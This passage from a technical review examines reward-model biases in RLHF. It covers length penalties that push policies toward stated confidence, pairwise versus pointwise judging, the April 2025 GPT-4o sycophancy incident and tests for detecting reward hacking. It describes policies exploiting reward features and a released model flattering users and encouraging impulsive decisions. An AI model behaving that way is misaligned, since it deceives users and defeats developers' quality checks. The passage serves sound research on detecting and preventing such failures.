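In every case, the correction stops the policy's responses from becoming much longer. In the first row, it also creates a drift towards confidence, which the reward for length had been holding down. In the last row, it reduces both the growth in length and the drift towards confidence. The reward model is the same in all three rows and would get the same score on any fixed set of responses. The outcome depends on how features vary together in the policy's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which four reference models lead to four different outcomes, from success to a fall in true quality. Every measurement on the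 test set is identical across the four, so even knowing the true reward of the test responses would not help predict the outcome.

To look for the effect in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A released reward model scored each response, and they subtracted λ points from the score for every 100 tokens. They did four runs for each value of λ.

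| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

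The experiment is strong evidence that a length penalty can do damage that a check of length would miss, since a developer would have seen shorter answers and concluded that the correction had worked. It is weaker evidence that the model began to exploit stated confidence instead of length. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The researchers also fixed the penalty in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model overvalued length, so the penalty may have been too large and lowered accuracy by cutting useful content.

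The training runs showed no significant change in sycophancy, although a length penalty might have encouraged it. Among 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a model could have shortened its replies by flattering people more often.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preference-learning biases. Evaluations of twelve methods reported that the trained policy's quality improved but did not track a stated set of other biases, and evaluations of thirteen did not measure the policy's true quality. Quality fell in at least one setting for the other five, two of them in the researchers' own retests. In one retest, a length correction lowered best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics by 3.6 points for one reward model.

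### Biases that side-by-side judging can add

So far the labels themselves have been fixed, but as noted earlier, side-by-side judging can also lead an evaluator to reward superficial differences.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ways of judging on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on 319 adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks attractive but does not follow the instruction. The table shows agreement with human preferences.

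| Judge | Adversarial: scored separately | Side by side | Ordinary: scored separately | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Side-by-side judging was better on ordinary pairs but worse on adversarial ones. The disadvantage on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be small for current models, which are much stronger. The researchers read 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the flaw in the worse answer before choosing it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on adversarial pairs rose from 68% to 78% when it assessed each answer alone before comparing them.

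Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report a larger contrast in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. Adding distracting features that the judge favored flipped about 35% of side-by-side preferences but only 9% of those based on separate scores. Part of the difference may reflect how coarse scores are, since a judge that gave every response a 4 would never flip but also couldn't rank the responses.

Both studies concern language models as judges. Jeong and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people who compared options directly also relied on superficial features, but they did not test human annotators. The possibility still matters for optimization because a policy's responses resemble those in ordinary pairs early in training and those in adversarial pairs once the policy has learned which responses the judge prefers.

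### The GPT-4o update and the missing experiment

The best-known failure of a reward signal in a released product involved unpaired ratings. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the checks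 that decided the release measured sycophancy.

The incident does not isolate the effect of missing pairs, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought several changes may have contributed. More importantly, agreeableness is a feature of the response, so a user who gives a thumbs-up to flattery might also choose the flattering answer from a pair. Matched comparisons would then have taught the reward model the same wrong slope for agreeableness. The incident is better evidence for measuring specific behaviours before release than for any particular label format.

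None of the studies discussed here changes only the pairing and then measures hacking. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) come close in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. They reward each response for its probability of beating a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the offset c(x) during policy training. They argue that this reward limits hacking because a probability cannot exceed 1. But they also replace the usual reward model with one that takes both answers as input together, so their results reflect both changes.

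The *Poolwise* reward models, trained with and without each prompt's average rating, are better suited to testing for reward hacking. One could train policies against each model and compare how far the learned reward diverges from an independent measure of quality. This would show fairly directly how removing the prompt effect affects hacking.

### A sequence of tests

A developer can start with the easiest check, swapping prompts. The developer scores both responses in each held-out pair under their own prompt and then under several others, and divides the average score gap under the other prompts by the average gap under the original ones. A ratio near 1 means the reward model hardly uses the prompt. Some of the gap under the other prompts will be legitimate, so the test should include pairs where people agree that the new prompt reverses the preference, for example because it asks for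 a one-line answer or a different format.

The next check is to balance features within pairs. RM-Bench does this for length and formatting, and a developer can build similar sets for other features by rewriting both the better and the worse answer in each style. Checking a sample by hand is worthwhile, because rewriting can change the content as well as the style. The reward model's accuracy when style favours the better answer, minus its accuracy when style favours the worse one, is a simple measure of its reliance on style. *HARVE* (2026) provides a broader set, RewardHackBench, with 1,203 pairs of one good and one hacked response, covering 13 patterns of hacking. Eight reward models failed badly on some of those patterns.

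The final test is to optimize the learned reward, because a reward can pass both checks and still be unsafe to optimize, as the calculation with length and confidence showed. Researchers can pick the best of N responses for increasing N, or run a short period of reinforcement learning, and check whether the learned reward rises while independently measured quality stalls or falls. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two reference models from different families and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality. Any correction to the reward model needs the same test, run with and without it.

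The judge must be a person or a model that has not learned from the same preference data as the reward model, because otherwise it may share the reward model's bias. Given the evidence on side-by-side judging, it is sensible to have the judge score a sample of responses one at a time as well as compare them directly, and to read the cases where the two results disagree.

Tracking features also takes far fewer prompts than detecting a small loss of quality. In the code-block example, use rises from 50% to 96% of responses, which a few dozen prompts would reveal. An 80% chance of detecting the loss of 0.05 points at full use would require about 3,900 prompts, assuming ratings as variable as HelpSteer's and one response from each policy to every prompt. A developer who sees a feature drift can ask annotators to compare answers with and without it, which takes far fewer labels than detecting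 a fall in the average rating.
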